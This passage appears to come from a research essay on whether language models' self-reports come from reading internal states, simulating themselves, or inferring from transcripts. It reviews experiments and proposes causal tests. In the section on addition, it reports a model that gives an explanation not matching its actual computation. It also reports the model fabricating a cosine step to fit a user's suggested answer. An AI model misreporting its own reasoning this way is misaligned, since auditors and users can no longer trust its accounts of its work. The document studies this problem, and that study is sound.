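"I take risks" might be a conclusion that the model draws now, or a description that it learned in training and repeats. A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a model starts out 20 percent confident that it is a gambler, because few AI assistants are. Its transcript contains three lotteries, and it gambled each time. A gambler picks the gamble with probability 0.9 and an ordinary assistant with probability 0.3, so each gamble is three times as likely if the model is a gambler. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio each time:

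odds = (0.2 / 0.8) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

This is a probability of about 87 percent. If the model had chosen the sure outcome three times, the same method would have given well under 1 percent. A model that repeats a stored description gives the same answer in both cases, so researchers can distinguish repetition from inference by changing the evidence in the conversation.

A stored description can still be accurate. Nisbett and Wilson found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say, at least roughly, how much weight they gave to various indicators, but suspected that they were remembering rules learned in their training. A chat model that describes its policy on dangerous requests may be doing the same. Its description is correct if its developers succeeded in training it to follow the rules it recites.

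A conversation's formatting alone can bring out one stored description or another. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models disclaimed more and used phrases like "I feel" less with the chat template, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, than without it. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controls the disclaimers. Adding this direction when the template was absent made models disclaim as if it were present.

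A tendency to disclaim in chats is part of a model's policy, so Maczan goes too far in concluding that what models say about themselves is not a fact about them. But a model that had weighed evidence about its nature would have no reason to change its conclusion when somebody removes the chat formatting.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Sampling temperature is a useful test of self-inference because the network never receives it as an input. Software applies it after the network has computed its scores, by dividing each score by the temperature T:

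P(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T)

In the earlier example, "Berlin", "a" and "Munich" had scores of 6, 3 and 2. At T = 0.5 their probabilities are about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003. At T = 2 they are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so the draw is much more random. The scores are the same either way, and the only trace of T is in which tokens the software picks.

A model could in principle use that trace better than an outsider, because it could compare the picked tokens with its own scores for them. The token "a" is about 66 times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, so a model that made this comparison would soon detect a run of unlikely picks. Another model would have only its own, somewhat different scores to use.

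Song and colleagues tested four GPT and Gemini models in June 2025. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), then judged whether its own temperature setting was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a "crazy" one and some for neither. The researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with three runs of each prompt. The models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the setting. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

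The researchers then showed all four models the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, along with the kind of sentence and the subject that the prompt had asked for. A model judging a sentence it had just written was no more accurate than another model judging it from the text, or than the same model judging it afresh, and accuracy was at chance in all three cases.

So the models inferred temperature from style, which was a bad guide. Their tie with outsiders is less informative than it looks, because no method worked for either of them. When Bellows's observers were as accurate as the women on intelligence, both groups were nearly perfect, which showed that an outsider's method was good enough. A newer model that kept track of its own unlikely choices might still do better than an outsider.

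### How to add 36 and 59

Addition, unlike temperature, happens inside the network. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer in one word. They found several parallel paths. One estimates the total at near 92. Another works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the final digit gives 95.

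When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The model had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Training had separately shaped the circuits that do the adding, and nothing had forced the explanation to match them. Like the shoppers, the model gave an explanation that any stranger would have found plausible, and a stranger who had never seen a trace of the network's computation would probably have given the same one.

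The model could still predict that it would answer 95, but a wrong account of the mechanism can lead to wrong predictions about other problems. The school method works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the explanation would expect the model to be just as reliable when adding two 12-digit numbers and answering in one word. Combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits is not guaranteed to work for numbers that long.

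Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. The researchers also gave the model a problem that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out unaided, and told it that the user had got 4 as the final answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the steps changed to fit. A model that later consulted this reasoning to learn how it solves such problems would conclude that it can calculate cosines, and an auditor with only the text could make the same mistake.

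### Models that don't know which model they are

Self-inference should be easiest when a model has plenty of relevant behaviour behind it. Recent models have solved enormous numbers of hard problems during reinforcement learning, so one might expect them to have a fair idea of how good they are. In a quick test of this, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models "Which AI model do you think you are?" without the system prompt that supplies this information in an ordinary chat. The models knew which family they belonged to, but not their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5) or even their tier (such as the small Haiku or the larger Opus).

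He also asked the models to estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. Variengien then gave models free access to the web and coding tools so that they could test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date.

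The mistakes about names show little on their own, because a model can't tell from its outputs whether its developer will call it 5 or 5.5. Somebody has to tell it. A model's behaviour does, however, determine its ability. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves come more from outside evidence, such as descriptions of earlier models in the training data, than from their own behaviour. This would explain why the guesses were too low, since the text a network learns from was mostly written before the network existed and so describes weaker AI systems.

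Other explanations could account for part of the result. Developers may have trained the models to be modest, and converting a few solved problems into a score requires some knowledge of the index. But these explanations are unlikely to fully account for how little the models updated after testing themselves. They had fresh evidence about themselves in the conversation, yet they updated most when given a date, which they used to reason about AI models in general. The equivalent in the lottery example would be a model that still answers about 20 percent after watching itself gamble.

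### When inference is knowledge

If a model reads a fair sample of its own choices and concludes that it likes risk, it knows this about itself, just as someone can know from her bank statements that she overspends.

Unlike a stored description, fresh inference is also grounded, because the policy causes the outputs and the outputs cause the report. If an adapter makes a gambling model cautious, the model's report will eventually change as cautious choices accumulate. But the report lags behind the policy, and at the start of a new conversation there are no choices to infer from.

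Inference also depends heavily on the sample. If a transcript contains only lotteries with small stakes, a model may wrongly predict how it would choose when the stakes are large, and a careful reader of the same transcript would make the same mistake.

The model can act on its conclusion right away, for instance by handing the next risky decision to a person, whereas an auditor who reads the logs a week later is too late to do so. The model may also save an auditor time by summarising outputs it has already read.

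But its report contains no information that isn't in the files. An auditor who started from the same assumptions and read the three lotteries would also put the probability that the model is a gambler at 87 percent. Suppose the model then says "I take risks", and the auditor treats this as new evidence as strong as the three gambles together. The odds would rise from 6.75 to about 182, and the probability to more than 99 percent, only because the auditor had counted the same three gambles twice.

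## What each account predicts

How a model arrived at the statement "I take risks" determines whether an auditor should treat it as new evidence. To find out how, researchers have to change the model or its situation and see whether the answer changes. The direct readout, self-simulation and self-inference accounts often predict different results.

### Comparing the model with an outsider

Researchers can train a model on questions about its own behaviour, train a second model on the same questions and answers, and compare the two on new questions about the first model. Self-inference predicts that the two will do equally well, because it uses only evidence that both models have. Some results look much like this. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the test items, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24, and their predictions about AI agents in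 general correlated with it at 0.28.

Self-simulation predicts that the model will beat the outsider, since no other model has the same policy to run. Direct readout predicts this too, since no other model has the same state to read. A clear win therefore counts against pure self-inference but doesn't distinguish between the other two accounts. A tie is weaker evidence, because an outsider can match a model that reads its own state if the fact is easy to guess.

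The outsider also has to be comparable to the model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that if two models learned from different data, or tend to generalise differently, one of them may predict itself better for that reason alone. Researchers can swap the roles of the two models to check that neither is just better at prediction. They can also choose an outsider that differs from the model only in its last stage of training.

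Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, sets a stricter standard, under which the outsider also has access to the model's inputs and outputs. The outsider can then run the same cases that the model would simulate, so the self-simulation account predicts that the two will do equally well. Under the direct-readout account, the model could still do better. This standard distinguishes the two accounts only if the model and the outsider get the same amount of computation.

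### Hiding or swapping the outputs

A model can't infer anything from past choices that it can't see. In a fresh conversation, a gambling model that relies on self-inference should fall back on what it knows about AI systems and call itself cautious. If it relies on simulation or readout instead, it should still call itself a gambler.

In a stronger test, researchers could swap in a transcript in which another model turned down three gambles, and present those choices to the gambling model as its own. Self-inference predicts that the model will now call itself cautious. But the transcript may actually make the model more cautious, in which case a simulation would give the same answer and be right. Researchers therefore have to offer the model a new lottery after the same transcript. If its probability of gambling only falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its description of itself changes to cautious,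 the result favours self-inference.

Models treat their own earlier answers differently from other text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to stick with an earlier answer it could see, but this bias disappeared when researchers told it the answer came from another model. Relabelling a transcript this way can show how much of the transcript's effect comes from the model taking the choices as its own.

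A model might also accept a false claim about its choices just to be agreeable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) controls for this. Fifteen models each chose between two responses, and the researchers then calmly told each model that it had preferred the one it rejected. In both controls, the researchers named the choice correctly, but they pressed the model to reconsider in only one. The original choice stayed in the conversation, so a model could catch the mistake by rereading. A test of self-inference would have to remove that choice from the conversation.

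Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, used software that replaced "the" with an odd word such as "scarf" whenever one of 19 open models produced it, and the model had to continue from there. Fewer than 0.1 percent of replies stated that a word had changed. Some attributed the odd word to a typo or the user's question, and Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. This fits self-inference, since a model that finds a word in its own output would normally conclude that it chose that word. However, the software garbled the models' attempts to comment on the problem, and nobody asked them about it. Cetoli found that the words after a swap were less predictable in all 19 models and concludes that the models registered the swap internally, but a nonsensical word would make the following words less predictable to any reader.

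These tests also need a fact for the model to report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to secretly choose one of ten options. Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained a choice of its own until the model answered. When the researchers asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When they instead wrote a choice into the context and labelled it secret, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent.

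### Lengthening the reply

Because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, a model's simulation of its own reply within one pass should get less accurate as the reply gets longer. Researchers could ask a model to predict, without written reasoning, whether it will gamble if it answers at once, after 50 words of reasoning or after 500. Suppose the model is right in 80, 66 and 52 percent of cases, and a matched outsider in 55, 53 and 50 percent. The model's advantage shrinks from 25 points to 13 and then to 2, as the self-simulation account predicts. The comparison with the outsider is needed because long replies are harder for anyone to predict.

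Under direct readout, if a state already favours the gamble before the reasoning starts, the advantage should persist as the reasoning gets longer, because that state is as easy to read before 500 words of reasoning as before 5. If the decision only emerges from the reasoning, readout fails because there is nothing to read in advance. Self-inference predicts no advantage at any length of reasoning.

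Binder and colleagues found that their models did badly on questions about long replies, such as what the main character would be called in a story they would write. This fits self-simulation, but the questions also differed in kind from the ones the models could answer. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and vary only the length of the reply. Even then, an advantage that held steady as replies got longer wouldn't prove readout, because the model might have a shortcut for predicting long replies.

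### Changing the behaviour without describing it

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on new choices alone, without any text describing the model, and then ask about its behaviour in a fresh conversation. Self-simulation predicts that the answer will change at once, because the model now runs its new policy. Direct readout predicts a change if the new behaviour depends on the same state as the report. Self-inference predicts no change until the model has seen some of its new choices.

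The fine-tuning examples contain the new choices, though, so the model might have memorised them. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning a model on another model's answers to one set of questions, then testing it on different questions where its behaviour had changed as a side effect. The training data don't contain its new answers to those questions.

*Introspective Coupling* reports a similar effect in models that learned to explain their behaviour. When further training changed their behaviour, for example how often they refused requests, their explanations changed to match, without new examples of correct explanations. This happened only while the explanations they learned from stayed close enough to what the models did.

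A report that changes along with the behaviour still need not depend on it, because the same training may have changed both.

### Causal bypassing

In the first diagram below, training shapes a state, and the state causes both the behaviour and the report. In the second, training shapes the state and separately teaches the model a description of itself.

```
Shared state

                     ┌──> behaviour
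training ──> state ──┤
                     └──> report

Separate learning

            ┌──> state ────────> behaviour
training ───┤
            └──> description ──> report
```

The second diagram shows causal bypassing, a term that Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, take from Morris and Plunkett. The behaviour and the report agree because they have a common cause, like two clocks set by the same radio signal, so changing one directly would not change the other.

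Suppose researchers fine-tune 50 copies of a model to gamble and 50 to play safe, then ask each copy which it prefers. They also find the activations that drive the choices and block them by setting them to the same average value in all 100 copies. The table shows invented results for each diagram, as the percentage of choices or reports that match a copy's training.

| | Shared state | Separate learning |
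|---|---|---|
| Choices | 96 | 96 |
| Reports | 90 | 90 |
| Reports, question reworded | 84 | 84 |
| Choices, state blocked | 50 | 50 |
| Reports, state blocked | 50 | 90 |

The data favour neither diagram until the researchers block the state. Once they do, the copies choose alike whatever their training. If the copies' reports depend on the same state, the reports also stop reflecting their training, but if the copies learned to report separately, those that used to gamble still call themselves gamblers.

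Real results may fall in between. If reports still match training in r percent of cases after blocking, the share of their accuracy above chance that depended on the state is

(90 − r) / (90 − 50)

For r = 70, this is one half. The calculation assumes that blocking removes all the information in the state and damages nothing else.

More observations of the same kind would not replace the intervention. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) shows that for any mechanism whose reports depend on the state, another could ignore the state and give the same reports by drawing them at random according to how often each one follows each prompt. Their reports would differ only when someone intervenes on the state.

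The same paper tests a case where the relevant state is missing. Three open models, while unsteered, had to predict how they would answer if researchers steered them towards an emotion such as joy. When the prompt contained example answers for a different emotion, the predictions shifted towards those examples. The shift was small, at most about 14 percent of the possible range, but it is the kind of error to expect when a model can only infer.

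Tang and colleagues found bypassing in models they had trained to report internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron at a certain word. After ordinary training, the reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one, reports on neurons in late layers were no better than chance at words before the end of the text. The models had learned to work out the usual value from other information. Training on both natural and replaced values fixed most of the problem, though the models still couldn't report neurons they hadn't been trained to report. Tang and colleagues therefore count reports as faithful only if they are accurate for both natural and replaced values. A model that did well only on replaced values would be detecting anomalies.

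Even a shared state may not be enough for self-knowledge. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning with an adapter often amounts to adding one constant vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a general concept. If the vector behind a model's gambling also makes it describe its user and a fictional accountant as risk-takers, its claim "I take risks" is weak evidence about the model itself. Researchers should therefore also ask the model the same question about others.

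### Are human reports any better?

The same worry applies to human reports. A woman whose parents always called her shy may have become shy as a result and also learned to call herself shy. Her description could then be true without depending on her shyness. If nobody asks her to rule this out, it may seem unfair to ask it of a model.

A possible bypass doesn't show that a report is ungrounded, as the objection says. But some human reports have passed tests of this kind. When a dentist numbs a tooth, the patient stops wincing and stops reporting pain, and a real anaesthetic does this far better than salt water even if she doesn't know which she got. Reports about dispositions are harder to check in people. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease make a few patients gamble compulsively, but nobody can erase a patient's memory of gambling before asking him about risk. Researchers can do the equivalent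 with a model by starting a new conversation.

The test is also more important for models, because developers often train them directly on descriptions of how they should behave. When Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their choices with the real causes, the explanations were often wrong. This is a reason to doubt more human reports, but it doesn't justify trusting models without testing them.

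### Intervening on the simulation

Blocking the state doesn't distinguish readout from simulation, because a model that simulates its choice uses the same state. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene later in the computation.

One test is to change the simulated answer. In the earlier example, a model works out that its reply would begin with "Kingdom" and then reports the second letter, "i". If researchers replace the internal representation of "Kingdom" with that of "Republic" at that stage, self-simulation predicts the answer "e". A model that reads the letter from some other state should still answer "i". Researchers would first have to find the representation, and they could miss it.

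Researchers can also damage parts of the network that come after the state. Suppose a state in layer 20 favours the gamble, and parts of layer 40 turn this preference into the choice of an option. If researchers damage layer 40 so that the model picks the safe option, a simulation runs through the same damaged parts and correctly predicts the safe option. Direct readout takes the preference from layer 20, so the model still reports, now wrongly, that it would choose the gamble. Self-inference also leaves the report unchanged until the model sees its new choices.

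Damage to the state itself is less informative, because both simulation and readout predict that the report will change. Researchers also need to damage other parts of similar size for comparison. If the model can no longer answer any question properly, the failure of its self-report is uninformative.

A report that survives the damage isn't conclusive either, because other parts of a network can compensate for an intervention and a feature may be spread over many neurons, as Tang and colleagues note. Atkinson and colleagues look for parts used for both choices and reports by removing layers of an adapter and comparing the effects on each.

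### The predictions side by side

The table assumes a fresh conversation unless the test supplies a transcript. The last column covers a description that the model learned separately in training, as in the second diagram.

| Test | Direct readout | Self-simulation | Self-inference | Separately learned description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider that can't run the model | Model does better | Model does better | Tie | Tie if the outsider had the same training data |
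| Outsider that can run the model, with equal computation | Model may do better | Tie | Tie | Tie if the outsider had the same training data |
| Model's outputs hidden | No effect | No effect | Report falls back on general assumptions | No effect |
| Another model's outputs swapped in, behaviour unchanged | No effect | No effect | Report follows the swapped outputs | No effect |
| Longer reply to predict | Advantage holds if the state is there from the start | Advantage shrinks | No advantage at any length | Accuracy depends on how well the description fits |
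| Behaviour changed by training, without new descriptions | Report changes if the new behaviour uses the same state | Report changes | No change until the model sees new outputs | Report changes if training also altered the description |
| State that drives the behaviour changed | Report changes | Report changes | No change until the model sees new outputs | No change |
| Damage between the state and the behaviour | Report stays the same and becomes false | Report follows the new behaviour | No change until the model sees new outputs | No change |

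In principle, three of these tests are enough to distinguish all four accounts. Swapping the outputs changes the report only under self-inference. Changing the state then distinguishes a learned description from readout and simulation, and damaging the part of the network that comes after the state distinguishes readout from simulation. All three tests require more than a chat window. The last two also require access to the activations and a good idea of where the behaviour comes from, and most users and many auditors have neither.

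### One model, several routes

A model may answer different questions about itself in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku could simulate adding 36 and 59 to predict that it will answer 95, yet describe the method taught in schools when asked how it does the addition. It could recall its developer's name and infer from the transcript that it has been rude. Binder and colleagues' models did better than outsiders on many questions about themselves, but not on whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?"

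An average over many questions can hide differences in how a model answers them. If a model simulates on half of the questions, with an advantage of 20 points, and infers on the rest, with no advantage, its average advantage is 10 points, which describes neither half. Any conclusion therefore has to be about a kind of report, not the model as a whole. An auditor who has shown that a model reads out its risk preference still doesn't know how it answers questions about its honesty.

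## Self-prediction compared with prediction by another model

With only prompts and fine-tuning, researchers can test whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. The test requires no access to either model's internals, so it works even on commercial models. Binder and colleagues established this approach in 2024, when they found that several models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. The main dispute since then has been whether a model does better because it is predicting itself, or only because it resembles the predicted model more than the other model does.

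### Llama and GPT-4o predict each other

The hypothetical questions required the models to predict the second character of an output and other properties, such as whether the next number in a sequence would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Binder and colleagues checked each prediction against the reply the model gives when software always picks the most probable token.

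Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to each kind of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers. They used six datasets for training and six others for testing, and asked about the same properties in both. A model might train on predicting the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then be tested on predicting the second character of the next animal it would add to a list. On the test datasets, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

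That improvement could have come from regularities that any model would pick up from the same examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of facts about Llama. They also swapped the roles. The table shows percentage accuracy on the test datasets.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
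|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted itself better than the other model did. Llama's advantage was about 17 points, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model, and GPT-4o's was about 13 points. GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama hardly improved after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2 percent. The setup even gave GPT-4o a slight advantage. Fine-tuning had changed Llama's behaviour slightly, and both models had to predict the changed behaviour. GPT-4o had been trained on that behaviour, while Llama had been trained on its behaviour before the change.

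The trained models' predictions also reflected how likely each answer was. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. The second character is then "a" 70 percent of the time, so a perfectly calibrated prediction gives "a" a probability of 70 percent. On questions like this, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 points without training, 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour and 8.7 after training on the model's own. The training examples contained only the most probable answer, so the model probably learned to use its existing distribution over animals, which already included the probabilities of the other answers.

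### Predictions that follow a change

In the second experiment, mentioned earlier, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these were answers to hypothetical questions. In their illustration, a model that used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" now continues it with "China", so the second character of its answer changes from "o" to "h".

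On new prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. At least 42.9 percent matched neither, so the predictions followed the change only roughly. Still, predictions based on a memorised description of the old policy would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

### Where the advantage disappears

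The models also failed at tasks that didn't involve long replies. GPT-4o, for example, predicted the third word of its output no better than always guessing the most common answer would.

Llama predicted with 74.5 percent accuracy whether "Are you sure?" would make it change an answer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5 percent. Evidently, Llama's tendency to change its answers follows patterns that another model can learn from examples. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, Binder and colleagues found that the training produced a consistent gain only on a task much like the trained ones.

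Newer and larger models do not seem to have an advantage of this kind without training. Blandfort and Pawar studied models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that a model's predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24. The average of the other models' answers about themselves correlated better with that behaviour, at 0.35. This comparison favours the other models, because averaging cancels out some of the noise in individual answers. In a fairer comparison, using a single model's answers, those answers fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by only 0.02.

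A result like this means little if all models behave alike, because a model then has nothing distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4 percent of the reliably measurable variation in a capability test was specific to individual models, compared with up to 97 percent in tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies. The models still predicted their own behavior poorly on the policy tests, but they saw only the start of each task and would have had to forecast a long interaction.

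### A twin instead of a stranger

Llama and GPT-4o had the same examples of Llama's behaviour, but before the first example Llama already had all of its habits, such as a tendency to name certain animals after "lion" and "zebra". A model that another lab had trained in almost the same way might have predicted Llama just as well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, by Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald, centres on this similarity objection.

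"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tests 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, none of them trained in self-prediction. Some are near twins, trained with the same recipe from different random starting weights. For each model, the paper compares the probabilities the model assigns to sentences with its answers to questions about those sentences.

Take S1, "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", and S2, the same sentence with "is". The direct measure is

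ΔDirect = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

With invented log probabilities of −20 for S1 and −22 for S2, ΔDirect is 2, so the model is about seven times as likely to produce S1. For the second measure, the researchers ask the model which sentence is better English, "1" or "2". If it gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2, the difference in log probability is 1.39 in favour of S1. They then swap the sentences, so that "2" stands for S1. If the model now gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4, the difference is 0.41. ΔMeta is the average of the two differences, 0.90. Averaging over both orders cancels any general tendency to answer "1".

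Suppose they do this for four sentence pairs with model A, its near twin and an unrelated model. The last two rows show alternative results for A's answers.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ΔDirect | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Twin's ΔDirect | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Unrelated model's ΔDirect | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| A's ΔMeta without self-access | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A's ΔMeta with self-access | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

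Without self-access, A's answers correlate at 0.95 with its own probabilities, 0.95 with the twin's and 0.63 with the unrelated model's. A researcher who left out the twin would see that A's answers fit A much better than the unrelated model, but would miss that they fit the twin equally well.

With self-access, the correlations are 0.99 for A, 0.71 for the twin and 0.28 for the unrelated model. Part of A's lead over the twin is still due to similarity, because the twin isn't a perfect copy. The twin's ΔDirect correlates with A's at 0.8, and the unrelated model's at 0.4. A straight line through those two models' results predicts 0.92 for a model with a similarity of 1, which is A. Only the remaining 0.07 is evidence of self-access. Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for this kind of excess with a regression over all pairs of models.

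The experiments found no advantage for self-prediction. On 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough to test this, a model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Once the regression accounted for how similar the models were, they predicted themselves slightly worse than expected. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. It also held for the largest models.

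However, these questions are about English, so a model has little chance to show self-knowledge by answering them. If S1 is better English, a model that says so has answered correctly, even if its own probabilities favour S2. The models also had no training in self-prediction, and the untrained models that Binder and colleagues tested did badly too. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. The lasting contribution of Song, Hu and Mahowald is the use of a near twin as a control, which Binder and colleagues did not have.

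Jack Lindsey considers both experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and thinks this is because a model has access to its own learned abstractions. He doesn't think the results show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything. If Llama has learned to group animals by habitat and GPT-4o by size, Llama can use habitat to predict which animal it would name next without representing that it groups them this way.

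This seems to be the simplest explanation of the results so far. It also implies that a twin with the same groupings would predict Llama nearly as well, so it explains the advantage but does not resolve the similarity objection.

### Questions on which models disagree

Models may differ most in what they have memorized. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's activations contain information about its own knowledge that another model's activations lack. They ran questions through three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families) and recorded the activations at the end of each question, before any answer. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. One probe used that model's own activations, and others used the other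 models' activations.

Across all questions, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly detected whether Gemma would succeed would therefore also be correct about Llama on about 80 percent of the factual questions, without containing any information specific to Llama.

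Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a question the model answers correctly above one it gets wrong (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations now did better than probes on the other model's. In an analysis that also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, their advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 on two of the three factual datasets and less consistent on the third. They had no advantage on mathematics questions.

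The difference between subjects makes sense, because whether a model can name the author of an obscure novel depends on what it has stored, while the difficulty of a sum depends mostly on the sum itself. The lead on factual questions also grew in the deeper layers, which is consistent with it coming from the retrieval of stored facts.

Restricting the test to disagreements puts the peer at a disadvantage, though, because the imaginary probe that detects Gemma's successes would be wrong about Llama on every question. The lead is good evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, but it exaggerates how useful that information is on ordinary questions, where the information made little difference.

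### A probe is not a report

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model knows whether it will answer correctly. Researchers train the probe on labels they have collected, and the model may be unable to use the information the probe extracts. Ashuach and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's own answers can diverge from a probe's. They gave OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a list of nine sentences and added a vector to its activations at one of them. Then they asked the model which sentence it was. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe identified the correct sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model did so 11.1 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of the model's main training, the probe was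 correct 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent.

A probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights still found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time. Such a network can't answer questions or know anything about itself. The probe works because the vector leaves a trace that spreads to later positions in the text.

One poor score also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to report something. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the fully trained model was right only 37.7 percent of the time.

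Under the conditions for knowing a policy, a successful probe shows at most that the model contains the information needed for a grounded report. For factual knowledge, researchers could test whether the model can use that information by training each model to state whether it will answer correctly, training a peer on the same facts, and comparing the two on questions where the models disagree. Binder and colleagues cite a roughly similar experiment by Kadavath and colleagues on models of the GPT-3 generation. Its results were mixed but mostly positive, though it did not isolate the questions where the models disagreed.

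### Learning to explain one's own activations

A model can also learn to describe its activations in words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B as the main model to be explained. Other researchers had already broken its activations down into many thousands of features, each with a short description of the text that activates it, such as city names. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B and several other models to produce a feature's description when given its vector as if it were a word, then tested them all on new features.

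Self-explanation took much less data than explanation by another model. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama reached 71 percent of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 percent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's. Li and colleagues describe self-explanation as about a hundred times more data-efficient, but that figure compares it with a method that copies the description of the most similar training feature, not with another model.

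The next table shows how well each model did after full training. The first column shows how closely its descriptions of new features matched the existing descriptions. The second shows how well its descriptions of whole activations, rather than single features, predicted where those patterns occur. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
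| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and a very similar training history, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The two models' activations were almost the same. The 70-billion-parameter model improved a great deal when Li and colleagues first trained a layer to convert the target's vectors into the larger model's format, so much of its difficulty came from the difference in format. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, Google's instruction-tuned version of it scored 57.1, while Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5 at explaining itself.

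Li and colleagues acknowledge that explanations improve the more similar the explainer is to the target, but still describe the results as evidence of privileged access. But on feature descriptions, the siblings came close to being matched outsiders, and they did as well as the target or better.

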